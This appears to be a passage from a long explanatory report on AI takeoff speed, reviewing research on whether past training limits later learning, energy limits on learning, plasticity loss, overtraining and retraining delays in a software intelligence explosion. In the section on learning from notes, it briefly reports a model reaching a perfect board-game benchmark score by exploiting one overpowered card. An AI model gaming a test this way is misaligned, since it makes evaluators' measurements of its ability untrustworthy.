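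A bowl-shaped objective can produce almost exactly this move. If its lowest point is at 4.99 and its curvature is 0.92, the runs move towards 4.99 and reach 3 on average by the end. The average objective falls from about 11.9 to 1.9, a drop of about 9.97. This is 7 per cent more than the smallest drop that could produce the move, mainly because the slope is steepest at the beginning. The centre of the cloud starts at a speed of about 4.6 and slows to 1.8 by the end, while the route that needs the smallest drop would keep a steady speed of 3.

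This inequality gives the minimum amount by which the objective must fall if the cloud makes a certain move. It doesn't cap improvement, but it does limit movement, because a cloud with only so much free energy to lose can travel only so far in the time allowed. Okanohara (2026), in *Learning as a Finite-Time Non-Equilibrium Process*, the slides for a talk that March, describes everything a learner can reach as lying inside a ball around its starting point. With 4 units of free energy to lose and one unit of time, the radius is 2. A limit on movement limits ability only if greater ability requires moving further.

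### Reachability and explosive growth

Okanohara argues that a system loses reachability rather than information when it learns. After training, the cloud is concentrated in a small region. Settings of the weights that would suit other tasks still exist, but reaching them now means moving a long way.

Suppose the runs in the example must next learn a task that requires a mean of −3 and a spread of 0.5. The squared distance would have been 9.25 from the original starting cloud, but it is 36 from the trained cloud, so the minimum cost is almost four times as high. The cost is higher because earlier training moved the network far in another direction, not because the network lacks capacity or data.

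A wide cloud is closer to a variety of future tasks but does worse on the present one. Okanohara sees this as the familiar trade-off between keeping old skills and acquiring new ones. He also uses the theory to explain why some training methods work well, such as curriculum learning, which starts with easy examples, and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. In his view, neither adds information, but both can lead the cloud along a more direct route.

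He concludes from this that even if the world contains unlimited structure to learn, a system can absorb it in finite time only at an irreversible cost. He argues that anyone who predicts instantaneous or arbitrarily explosive growth in intelligence is therefore assuming that the cost vanishes, that learning time is infinite or that the theory's assumptions fail.

### How little the speed limit rules out

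Okanohara calls this a conceptual implication, not a concrete bound on any particular system, and says that it does not preclude rapid improvement. His caution is justified, because the theory relates the speed of a change to the entropy production it requires but doesn't specify how much entropy production a system can sustain. The required amount becomes infinite only for a change that takes no time. It would be finite for a takeoff lasting a year, a week or an hour, and even Yudkowsky's scenario took about a week in Hanson's summary.

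Excess entropy production is a squared distance between settings of the weights divided by a time, so it doesn't measure electricity use either. A chip uses about the same energy for an update that moves the weights a long way as for one that barely moves them. Okanohara expects excess entropy production to show up as unstable or poorly reproducible training, not as worse final performance. That would be a nuisance for developers, but it isn't obviously a barrier to takeoff.

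The formula also uses optimisation time, which is roughly the number of updates multiplied by their size, rather than clock time. If new chips run ten times as fast, a training run of 100 days takes 10 days, but the network goes through the same updates and ends with the same weights, so the bound in optimisation time doesn't change.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026, substantially revised that September) includes the mathematics needed to see this. It adds a factor called mobility, which measures how far the weights move in a unit of time for a given slope. Chips that do ten times as many updates a second multiply the mobility by ten in clock time, so the cloud in the example makes its move in a tenth of the time. Its entropy production rises from about 9.9 to 99, as the speed limit requires, but the average objective falls by the same 9.97 as before. If the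 mobility had stayed at its old value, the objective would have had to fall by at least 92.57 for the cloud to move that fast.

Training may still need a minimum number of updates, because each one starts from the weights left by the last and very large steps make training unstable. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum essay, argues more generally that a learner has to build its inferences one after another, so there is probably a mathematical limit to how fast anything can learn. Adding chips in parallel might not speed up such a sequence much, but faster chips still would.

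Distance between weights is also a poor guide to differences in behaviour. In a network with eight hidden units, the small calculating elements between its input and its output, swapping two units along with their connections changes the weights but not the result. Eight units can be ordered in 40,320 ways. If the units are of a common symmetrical type, reversing the signs of all the weights attached to any one of them also makes no difference, which multiplies the total by 256. More than ten million settings of the weights then compute the same function. Some of these settings are far apart, so the weights could change a lot without the network learning anything. Okanohara's slides list symmetry, and a version of the theory based on what networks compute, as future work.

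A rival theory that also borrows from thermodynamics suggests that a network's history may matter less than the distances between weights imply. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, describes how training on sufficiently rich data pushes two networks towards the same statistical equilibrium in how they represent the world. If that is right, networks with different histories could learn much the same concepts while their weights remained far apart.

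Finally, the theory describes a network that is trained continuously, but a laboratory can go back to a saved copy or start again with random weights.

### The stronger claim and its withdrawal

In the slides from March 2026, Okanohara went considerably further than the speed limit and described failure in continual learning, where a system learns one task after another, as inevitable. Okanohara reasoned that training squeezes the cloud in some directions, that successive squeezes multiply, and that a direction lost early can't be recovered. Once a new task needed more free directions than the old one had left free, the network would have to forget. A proof of this would have been the strongest possible theoretical support for the history-based account.

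In the September revision, Okanohara withdrew the claim and thanked Akihito Sudo for the counterexamples that exposed the error. One counterexample uses three weights, x, y and z. The old task requires z to be 0, and the new task requires x and y to take certain values. The withdrawn theory implied that the network would forget the old task, even if training on that task had lasted no time at all. But ordinary training on the new task moves x and y to their targets and leaves z unchanged, so the network learns the new task without forgetting the old one.

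Later training can also restore lost room. If one stage halves the distance between neighbouring runs and the next multiplies it by four, the runs end up twice as far apart as they started. Entropy production doesn't imply forgetting either, since a cloud of runs that moves away and then returns to its starting point has produced entropy but ends up unchanged.

The revised theory is narrower and addresses which changes future training can make to a network from its present state, and how much effort they take. "Effort" is again not physical energy here, but the squared strength of the pushes that training applies, added up over time.

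Okanohara's main example has two weights, x and z, both starting at 0. The old task requires z to stay at 0, and the new task requires x + z to equal 1. Training moves z easily, but a push on x has only a fraction, a, of its normal effect. The network can learn the new task with little effort by moving mostly z, but this damages the old skill. To keep the old skill, it must move only x. The table gives the minimum effort over one unit of time.

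| Effect of a push on x (a) | Learning the new task | Learning it and forgetting nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 100 |

When a is 0.5, a developer with an effort budget of 1.25 can teach the new task only by harming the old one. As a shrinks toward zero, the effort needed to learn without forgetting grows without limit, though such learning is impossible only when a is exactly zero. This assumes that effort means the pushes applied to the weights. If it means the movement of the weights instead, the effort needed is the same for any nonzero a.

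A network's training history can affect the value of a even when it isn't visible in the weights. The program that trains a network, called an optimiser, often keeps running averages of its past updates, so two networks with identical weights but different stored averages may respond differently to the same new lesson. A developer can reset those averages, though Okanohara warns that this won't always help. He chose the relation between history and a for illustration and did not derive it from a real optimiser.

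He ran a small experiment on a related idea. He trained networks with eight hidden units on up to 50 simple tasks in turn, then gave them new ones, either keeping or resetting the optimiser's stored averages. He tested whether a measure of the network's immediate response to training, which takes those averages into account, would predict its progress over the next 20 updates. A simpler measure based only on the slope of the error predicted progress better in all five sets of runs, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.20 to 0.57 for his measure. The experiment neither confirms nor refutes the full theory, because it tested only a rough stand-in for the quantities in the table.

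The remaining proof shows that earlier training can make some kinds of later learning harder in simple models, which is much weaker than showing that it must. Showing that early training permanently prevents later abilities would take experiments on real networks.

### The energy limit

Learning also requires physical energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is now the actual temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, apply the principle to learning. A machine with limited memory must eventually erase something old to store something new. They conclude that over many rounds, at room temperature, it can't learn more than about 3.5 × 10^20 bits about the world per joule of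 heat.

The argument builds on a 2017 result by Sebastian Goldt and Udo Seifert. The information a learner gains about its data, in bits, can't exceed the physical entropy it produces divided by k ln 2. A learner can't learn more about the process behind the data than about the data themselves, so the same limit applies to its knowledge of the world. If its memory returns to the same average state after every round, the only entropy to count comes from the heat it releases.

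The limit holds only if the energy used to blank the machine's memory is counted. If the machine is given memory that is already blank, a reversible operation can copy information into it while releasing almost no heat, as long as the operation runs slowly enough. The machine then seems to learn using almost no energy, but only because the energy that blanked the memory has been left out. According to *Bits per Joule*, a forum post about the same work, the limit also applies to quantum computers, since they too must prepare their memory and measure their results. Cooling a machine lowers the minimum, but refrigeration also uses energy.

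Present systems are far below this limit. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion weights. On a standard test, the larger model needs about 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token, which saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more than training the smaller one. The gain was therefore about 0.1 bits per joule of extra energy, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the limit.

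That gap is only a rough guide. The figure of 0.1 assumes a billion tokens, and a trillion would have made it 100. The limit also concerns knowledge of the world, and text compression is only a proxy for that. But no reasonable choice would bring today's models anywhere near the limit. Closing a gap of 21 orders of magnitude would take more than 70 doublings of efficiency. Even at one doubling every three months, the recent pace of software progress that Davidson and Houlden assume, this would take about 18 years.

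Both sides can accept that such a ceiling exists. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* treats infinite progress as an artefact of simplified models. *Bits per Joule* likewise concludes that physics rules out endless gains in efficiency but not rapid gains in capability. An AI could also acquire more energy and machines instead of using them better. The speed of light would then become the obstacle, because distant parts of a system can't coordinate quickly, though this would hardly slow a system on a single planet.

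Returns to extra training energy are already diminishing, which Takahashi and Hayashi attribute to algorithms and engineering losses rather than thermodynamics. On the usual scaling curves, after a tenfold increase in training energy, each additional joule improves prediction only about a twelfth as much as before. These diminishing returns matter far more for takeoff in the next few decades than Landauer's bound does.

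### Intelligence as preserved structure

Several other writers hold that intelligence depends on structure that a system has built up and kept. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the useful work a system does towards a goal, divided by the information it irreversibly processes in doing so. In the ideal case, preserving useful internal structure requires no irreversible processing. A system that destroys such structure has to rebuild it before it can perform as well again, and the extra processing lowers its score. Fagan concludes that systems that erode their own structure limit themselves in the long run.

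Fagan's favourite illustration is a device that must decide whether an incoming signal has a certain frequency. An oscillator with the right natural frequency gives the answer in one event, by synchronising with the signal or failing to. A digital circuit has to count cycles and update its memory many times, and ten times the precision requires at least ten times as many updates. Fagan therefore rates the oscillator as more intelligent at this task. The example shows how much work a well-fitted structure can save. It also shows that his measure of intelligence concerns efficiency at a given task, since the oscillator can't do anything else.

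The minimum energy physically needed for rebuilding is also tiny. Restoring a trillion bits at Landauer's limit would take about three billionths of a joule. Retraining a large model takes far more because today's chips and algorithms are wasteful, and advocates of the compute-based account expect both to improve. Fagan also doesn't think physics will restrain every system. He considers AIs that preserve their structure the harder problem for safety.

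*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) includes layered learning in its account of general intelligence. Unlike one-time training, layered learning lets new knowledge transform what a system already knows instead of replacing it. In *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings*, Truong and Truong (2026) suggest how one might detect a lack of such growth. They define a system's ceiling as the best performance it could reach with its current resources, objectives and internal structure, and they worry that training often fixes this ceiling in place too early.

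Truong and Truong estimate the ceiling by generating puzzles in which a system must craft an object from raw materials within a limited number of actions. They make the puzzles harder by requiring longer plans, adding constraints or hiding some of the rules. The ceiling is the hardest level at which the system succeeds at least 70 per cent of the time. They also check whether its solutions differ from earlier ones, because a system may get faster at familiar problems without becoming able to solve new kinds.

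In these results, early training mostly improved efficiency below a stable ceiling. Later, the ceiling rose in distinct steps with the same resources, and the solutions became more varied. This supports the idea that structure matters as well as compute. But the results describe general patterns and provide little evidence about how large AI systems behave. The ceiling is also not permanent, since later training can raise it.

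Heylighen (2026) explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* why a mind needs such structure. Someone answering a question in 500 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, could write 10^2000 different answers. As in chess, trying every combination is hopeless, because a program running a million times faster could explore answers only one and a half words longer. An intelligent system must therefore ignore nearly all the possibilities from the outset.

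Heylighen thinks animals can do this because evolution has given them built-in filters. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Language models learned what is relevant from billions of human documents. On this account, their intelligence depends on a long history of selection that happened elsewhere, and extra speed is useful only because that history has already narrowed the search.

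The argument is convincing about the need for filters but not about how long they take to acquire. Evolution took billions of years, whereas a language model learns much of the result in a single training run. AlphaZero acquired its filters for chess through self-play. Both cases suggest that a machine can acquire some of these filters quickly if it has enough computation and either good data or a reliable way to tell success from failure.

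### Speed and scale as better equipment

Some critics of the word "superintelligence" argue that speed, memory and copying only make the same kind of intelligence better equipped. In their view, there are a limited number of basic ways to deal with a problem, such as finding more resources or reinterpreting the question. A faster machine uses them sooner and on a larger scale. An AI that improves itself gets better at using them, but it approaches a limit instead of discovering a new way to think. These critics still see serious dangers, because an ordinary error could spread through financial markets or power grids before anyone had time to react.

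It is unclear what evidence would count against this view. Its supporters ask whether a machine can do anything that people couldn't do, or at least understand, with unlimited time. But a patient enough person could carry out any computer program by hand, so if the test is what people could do, no program could qualify as a new kind of intelligence. Takeoff speed doesn't depend on the answer, because millions of fast copies of an ordinary mind might meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence without any new way of thinking.

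The critics have a stronger case if they mean that better equipment can't replace missing concepts, as in Genewein and colleagues' example of a model trained only on science from before Newton. People took 228 years to get from Newton's *Principia* to Einstein's general relativity. Much of that time went into thinking, which a faster mind could have shortened. But some of it went into building instruments and making observations, and nobody knows how much of the delay would have remained for a mind a million times as fast.

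## Whether past training restricts what a system can learn next

Researchers can test part of this disagreement directly by training a network on one thing, then on another, and checking whether the first training still affects the second. According to the history-based account, it should, and it should sometimes interfere. On the compute-based account, enough further training overcomes a bad start, and if it doesn't, the developer can start again with a new network.

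Two networks with different training histories may stay different internally without either performing worse, so a lasting effect alone doesn't show that past training restricts learning. Past training may also hinder new learning, so that one network struggles with a task that another of the same design learns easily. For takeoff, the most important question is whether past training limits the best system anyone could build. One network's failure to learn doesn't show this, because the company that trained it may still be able to build a better one.

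### Traces that survive identical training

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, looked for traces of past training in pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the same two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence. Without this shared stage, each network would simply be better at the digits it had seen last, because networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting).

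Mutlu ran 20 pairs for 10,000 shared updates. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, with no more than 0.2 percentage points between them. Mutlu then showed both networks the same images and measured how similarly two of their inner layers responded. The difference score is 0 if the layers represent the images in the same way and approaches 1 if they have nothing in common. It averaged 0.139 across those 16 pairs, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for about 3 in every 100 images.

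Five pairs went on to 50,000 shared updates, more than ten times the length of the separate training, which took about 4,700. By the end, the accuracies were 0.18 points apart on average, but the difference score was 0.190, compared with 0.153 after 10,000 updates. The score clearly wasn't falling towards zero, though five pairs are too few to establish that it was rising.

The networks' training histories had much less effect on what information they contained. Mutlu froze the networks from the 20 original pairs and trained a simple new classifier on top of each. With 25 labelled examples of each digit, the classifiers built on the two histories differed by about 1 percentage point on average. With 500, the difference was less than 0.1 points. The order of training may have affected how easily a learner could use the information when examples were scarce, but both networks still contained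 it.

The result also appeared when both stages used the same digits, upright in one stage and turned on their side in the other. All five pairs reached matching accuracy, and their difference score averaged 0.162.

One possible cause is that parts of the network stop adjusting. A standard hidden unit outputs zero when its total input is negative, and training can't change its incoming weights while it does. Mutlu repeated the long runs with units that keep a slight response to negative inputs. After 50,000 updates, the average score was 0.115 with these units and 0.155 with standard units trained at the same rate. The modified units had the lower score in all five pairs.

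The traces may have survived because nothing was removing them, rather than because the networks resisted change. Late in the shared stage, the networks probably classified nearly all the training images correctly, which would have left little error to move the weights. Mutlu also had no comparison pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the individual images in a different sequence. Some of the measured difference might appear in any two networks whose training diverged early for any reason.

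### Two paths to the same setting

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, found signs of a more harmful trace in Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. Pollanen trained it with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of answers to teach a model which kind people prefer. A setting called β affects how this training balances people's preferences against the model's original behaviour, and Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure. One path took 200 training steps at β = 0.01. The other took 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01, so both finished at the same setting.

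Pollanen scored the models on three logic problems by comparing the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers. On average, the direct-path model gave right answers about a third more probability per token than wrong ones (a score of +0.29), while the detour model gave them about a tenth less (−0.12). Scores for following a required format were also lower after the detour.

This evidence is thin. Pollanen repeated each path with only five random seeds, the numbers that set the random parts of a training run. For the logic result, one standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.032, and another that makes fewer assumptions gave 0.0625. The second test can't give a lower value with five pairs, even when all of them differ in the same direction, as these did. Mistral-7B also behaved erratically around this setting, with some repeated runs at the same β giving logic scores with opposite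 signs.

The detour was also twice as long as the direct path. Pollanen did not compare it with 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training, rather than the order of the settings, could have caused the loss. The experiment is a reason to run a larger one with more seeds, more problems and paths of equal length.

### Damage from early training

In 2017, Achille, Rovere and Soatto asked in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* whether early training could do lasting harm to a neural network, as early experience can to an animal. A kitten that can't see properly through one eye in its first weeks, for example, may never gain normal vision in that eye, even if the eye itself later works. Biologists usually attribute such critical periods to chemical changes in the ageing brain, but artificial networks have no such chemistry.

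Researchers trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, blurring the photographs for the first part of training. The network then trained on sharp versions for 160 more passes through the data, the same number as a comparison network that never saw blurred photographs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network finished with far more errors than the comparison network, up to three times as many. In a related test, 40 passes of blur did the most harm when they began about 30 passes into training and hardly any when they came late.

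Other kinds of bad data did less harm. Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or shuffled category labels recovered almost completely. Pure noise also hurt less than blur, although it contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues explain that the blurred pictures falsely taught the network that images have no fine detail, while noise taught it nothing about images. If so, what a network learns early matters more than how much it learns.

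*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. Interfering with one of two input channels did the most damage early in training, and the damage was greater in networks with more layers. Critical periods may therefore be a general feature of learning in layered networks, with their severity depending on the data and the number of layers.

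Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could repair the damage. Pawlak (2025) reproduced the drop in accuracy in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* but found that most of it was avoidable. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to the weights, as training proceeds. In this experiment it shrank by 3 per cent with each pass, so after 100 passes of degraded images the network started learning from good ones at less than 5 per cent of the original rate.

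When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its starting value at that point, the gap almost closed. Pawlak also trained networks on 1,000 images before giving them the full set of 50,000, which normally leaves them worse than networks trained on the full set throughout. Resetting the rate removed that gap entirely. Achille and colleagues had seen critical periods even with a constant learning rate, so the shrinking rate can't be the whole explanation. However, a constant rate that was too low could have had a similar effect.

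Pawlak found a subtler problem when only some categories had degraded pictures early in training. The networks later mistook pictures from other categories for members of the degraded ones, even when overall accuracy was high. A developer who looked only at the average score could miss this damage, and resetting the learning rate was less effective against it.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

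Ordinary training might reduce a network's ability to learn new things, called its plasticity, even when nothing is wrong with the data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting because a network can remember its old tasks perfectly and still be unable to learn a new one.

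In one experiment, neural networks learned a series of tasks, one after another. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 pictures. The tasks didn't get harder, so any decline in accuracy had to come from the networks. On early tasks, they reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on new pictures. By the 2,000th task, their hidden layers had become almost useless for learning anything new, so they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

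In a second experiment, earlier training helped a network at first but later made it less accurate. The network learned to recognise five categories of picture, then ten, and so on up to a hundred. It kept training on the old pictures, so forgetting them doesn't explain the result. It initially outperformed a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. After about 40 categories the advantage had gone, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the new network's.

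Continued training can make a system worse even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues used a standard trial-and-error method to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. A robot that learns by trial and error produces its own data, so when the way it moves changes, the data it learns from next changes too.

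In the failing networks, many hidden units had gone dormant or become near-copies of one another. Popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the loss of learning ability worse. Dohare and colleagues tested a remedy called continual backpropagation, which adds one step to ordinary training. It keeps a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes to the units after it, and occasionally replaces the least useful one. The replacement gets random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The algorithm doesn't replace the new unit for a set number of updates, which gives it time to become useful.

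The algorithm rarely replaces units, averaging about one every 200 updates in the 512-unit last layer of the 100-category network. These replacements eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment, and the walking robot kept improving throughout its training. Simply penalising large weights also worked well in several tests. Dohare and colleagues concluded that standard training methods cause the problem and that it isn't inherent in neural networks.

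It isn't clear how much of this applies to the largest AI systems. When Dohare and colleagues varied the size of a network, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. The loss can be severe after thousands of tasks but may not appear after a few, and a language model normally goes through only a few stages of training. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models systematically because it was too expensive.

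Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, also co-wrote the plasticity paper. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments are better evidence about plasticity than about forgetting, and they don't show that the cure works in a leading language model.

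### Language models that change too easily

In language models, more training can cause what looks like the opposite problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights whose developers had saved copies during pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned copies from different stages, training each one further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

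Before fine-tuning, the copies trained on more text were always better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on several general tests. It performed about as well as a copy trained on half as much text. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the copies to work with images, the longer-trained ones kept getting better at the new task but lost more of their earlier abilities.

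To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. The same noise did more harm to models that had trained for longer. Extra pretraining improved the models but also made them more fragile, and beyond a certain point the fragility outweighed the improvement. Smaller adjustments during fine-tuning reduced the damage but could prevent the model from learning the new task well.

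Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only partly reassuring, because that model was trained on about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model. The larger model might need some 21 trillion tokens to be equally overtrained.

Lowering the learning rate, rather than adding more text, may be what makes models forget more during fine-tuning. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate steady for most of pretraining and lowered it towards the end. The model's tendency to forget during fine-tuning jumped when the rate came down. Rofin and colleagues think lower rates let a model settle on weights where small changes have large effects on its output. They suggest keeping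 the rate higher in pretraining, or lowering it for a shorter time, and using the smallest adjustments in fine-tuning that still teach the new task.

Their evidence comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and they acknowledge they haven't proved that the lower rate is the cause. If they are right, an overtrained model is too plastic, because it learns new things readily and loses old ones in the process. Dohare's networks were not plastic enough. Both problems result from past training, but they need different remedies, and neither fits the simple picture that learning makes a system steadily more rigid.

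### Learning from notes

Today's leading language models mostly avoid both problems during use because their weights stay fixed. They can still learn from experience by writing down what worked and rereading it later. Epoch AI tests this with EBR-bench, in which models take notes as they repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated and fairly obscure wilderness board game. Epoch AI describes the test as a proxy for learning on the job.

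In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert players. In October, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned.

Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, gaining almost as much from practice as people did. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which measures how well agents learn from feedback during very long tasks, found that agents' learning speed had roughly doubled every three months across successive generations of models.

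These gains count against the view that a system can no longer learn anything important once its training has ended. They don't show that anyone has solved continual learning in the weights. A model that plays its tenth game with good notes has the same weights as it had in its first, so its plasticity hasn't been tested. Notes have practical advantages over weights, since a developer can read them, correct a mistake in them, or give them to a thousand other copies of the model. But they can help a model only as far as it can already understand and use them, and nobody knows how much of a scientist's training such notes could hold.

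### Starting again

The main reply to the history-based account is that a developer doesn't have to keep working with a damaged network. The experiments support this, because each compared a worse network with a better one that somebody could also build. Achille and colleagues could tell that blur had done harm only because a network of the same design, trained on sharp pictures, did better. Dohare and colleagues measured the loss of plasticity against a network trained from scratch. Springer and colleagues compared the worse copy of OLMo with an earlier one, and Pollanen's direct path did better than the detour.

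The evidence therefore shows that past training leaves traces in small networks, and that these traces can hinder later learning under some common training methods. It doesn't show that they limit what anyone could build. To show that, researchers would have to find the same limit whether they changed the order of training, restarted from an earlier copy or trained a new system from scratch, and none of these experiments tested that.

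Developers have several ways to work around the effects of a network's past training. The simplest is to make copies, train them in different ways and keep whichever does best. Each copy still starts with everything the original learned, including its flaws. If those are the problem, a developer can go back to a checkpoint, a version saved earlier in training. OLMo-1B's developers, for example, could have fine-tuned the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens instead of the final one. But going back loses whatever the model learned afterwards, and it works only if someone notices the damage and can tell roughly when it began. The confusions that Pawlak found would be easy to miss because overall accuracy was high.

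Distillation removes more of the effects of past training. The new network learns from the old one's outputs but has its own weights, so it needn't inherit dormant units or a fragile arrangement of weights. It may well inherit the old network's mistakes, since it learns to imitate those too.

Training from scratch discards the old weights. According to Dohare and colleagues, when developers have substantial new data, they most often retrain this way, although a single run can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. But the new network usually learns from much the same human writing as the old one. Genewein and colleagues' imagined model would still lack calculus however often a developer retrained it on science from before Newton. If the training data also include text that earlier models wrote, the new model may learn some of their errors. The history that is hardest to escape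 may therefore be in the data rather than in any one network's weights, and a company can't remove it by retraining.

### How much time retraining costs

A system can be retrained from scratch, but the fastest scenarios in the compute-based account leave little time for that. If each improvement in AI research had to wait for another three-month training run, a software-driven intelligence explosion might be much slower than the simplest growth equations suggest. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimates the delay in two ways.

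The first is a simple argument about doublings. Suppose AI does all the work of AI research, and software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Five was Davidson's central guess, with a plausible range from about two to more than ten. For the whole cycle of research and training to run twice as fast, each training run must also take half as long. A company can halve the training time by using one doubling of training efficiency to finish sooner rather than to build a better model. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

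The penalty from retraining is larger when progress would otherwise have accelerated faster. If the pace would have doubled after one doubling of software, retraining would raise that to two doublings, and the acceleration would take twice as long. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply that the pace doubles only after about twenty doublings of software, so one more would add just 5 per cent.

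Davidson's second estimate is a simulation that begins on the day AI takes over AI research, when software is improving about ten times as fast as it did when he wrote. In one version, better algorithms take effect at once, and all the compute goes into finding more of them. In the other, half the compute goes into continually retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before the equations reach infinity. Real progress would hit some limit first, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing the two versions.

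| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first model took 100 days | Retraining, first model took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time if the first model took 100 days to train, and about doubles it if the first model took 30. These delays are much longer than 20 per cent because the simulation starts abruptly, with training runs still as long as they were when progress was slow. The first argument assumes that companies shorten their runs as progress speeds up. Retraining is therefore less of an obstacle if automation is gradual than if a breakthrough comes suddenly, while training runs are still long.

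Forethought concludes from this that retraining wouldn't stop software progress from accelerating, but that the explosion would probably take at least ten months unless training runs had already shrunk to about a month. It could be faster if large gains came from changes that don't need a new model, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run the existing one. It could be slower if companies can't shorten a run by spreading the work over more chips. Forethought's main analysis of software explosions also treats long training runs as an obstacle that companies could work around.

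The difference between five months and sixteen matters a lot to people trying to respond, because the extra eleven months might be long enough to test one generation of models before the next arrives. The delay comes from the length of training runs, which shrinks as algorithms and chips improve, and it isn't the kind of barrier that the strongest history-based claim requires.

However, the simulation adds each day's new training to the AI's existing total, which assumes that a network can keep absorbing better training indefinitely. This conflicts with the history-based account. If the network were losing its plasticity, the company would have to discard the earlier training and start again with a new network. After 60 days in the simulation, training is four times as efficient as at the start, so a new network using half the company's compute would need 50 days to repeat the original 100-day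 run. Once training was 100 times as efficient, it would need two days. Loss of plasticity would therefore slow a software explosion most in its first months, when remedies such as continual backpropagation would also help most.

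## Whether capabilities jump or only appear to

When people look for signs of a takeoff in charts of past progress, they use "jump" for two different patterns. In a jump in level, a measure rises suddenly and then goes on improving at its old rate. In a change in slope, the measure improves faster from some date on, without a sudden rise. Suppose a capabilities index has been gaining 10 points a year. A one-off jump of 20 points puts it permanently two years ahead of the old trend. If the pace doubles to 20 points a year instead, the index is one year ahead after a year and ten years ahead after ten. Only the jump in level counts as discontinuous progress, though the change in slope may do more to shorten a takeoff.

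### How steady improvement produces a step

A test score can also jump while the ability behind it improves smoothly. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the task about 0.5 per cent of the time, because 0.9 to the power of 50 is about 0.005. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes about 60 per cent of the time, so someone who tests only the whole task sees a useless system become useful.

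The table shows the chance of finishing tasks of three lengths as the error rate per step repeatedly halves. If the error rate halves once a year, each row is a year later than the one above.

| Error rate per step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.625% | 94% | 73% | 29% |

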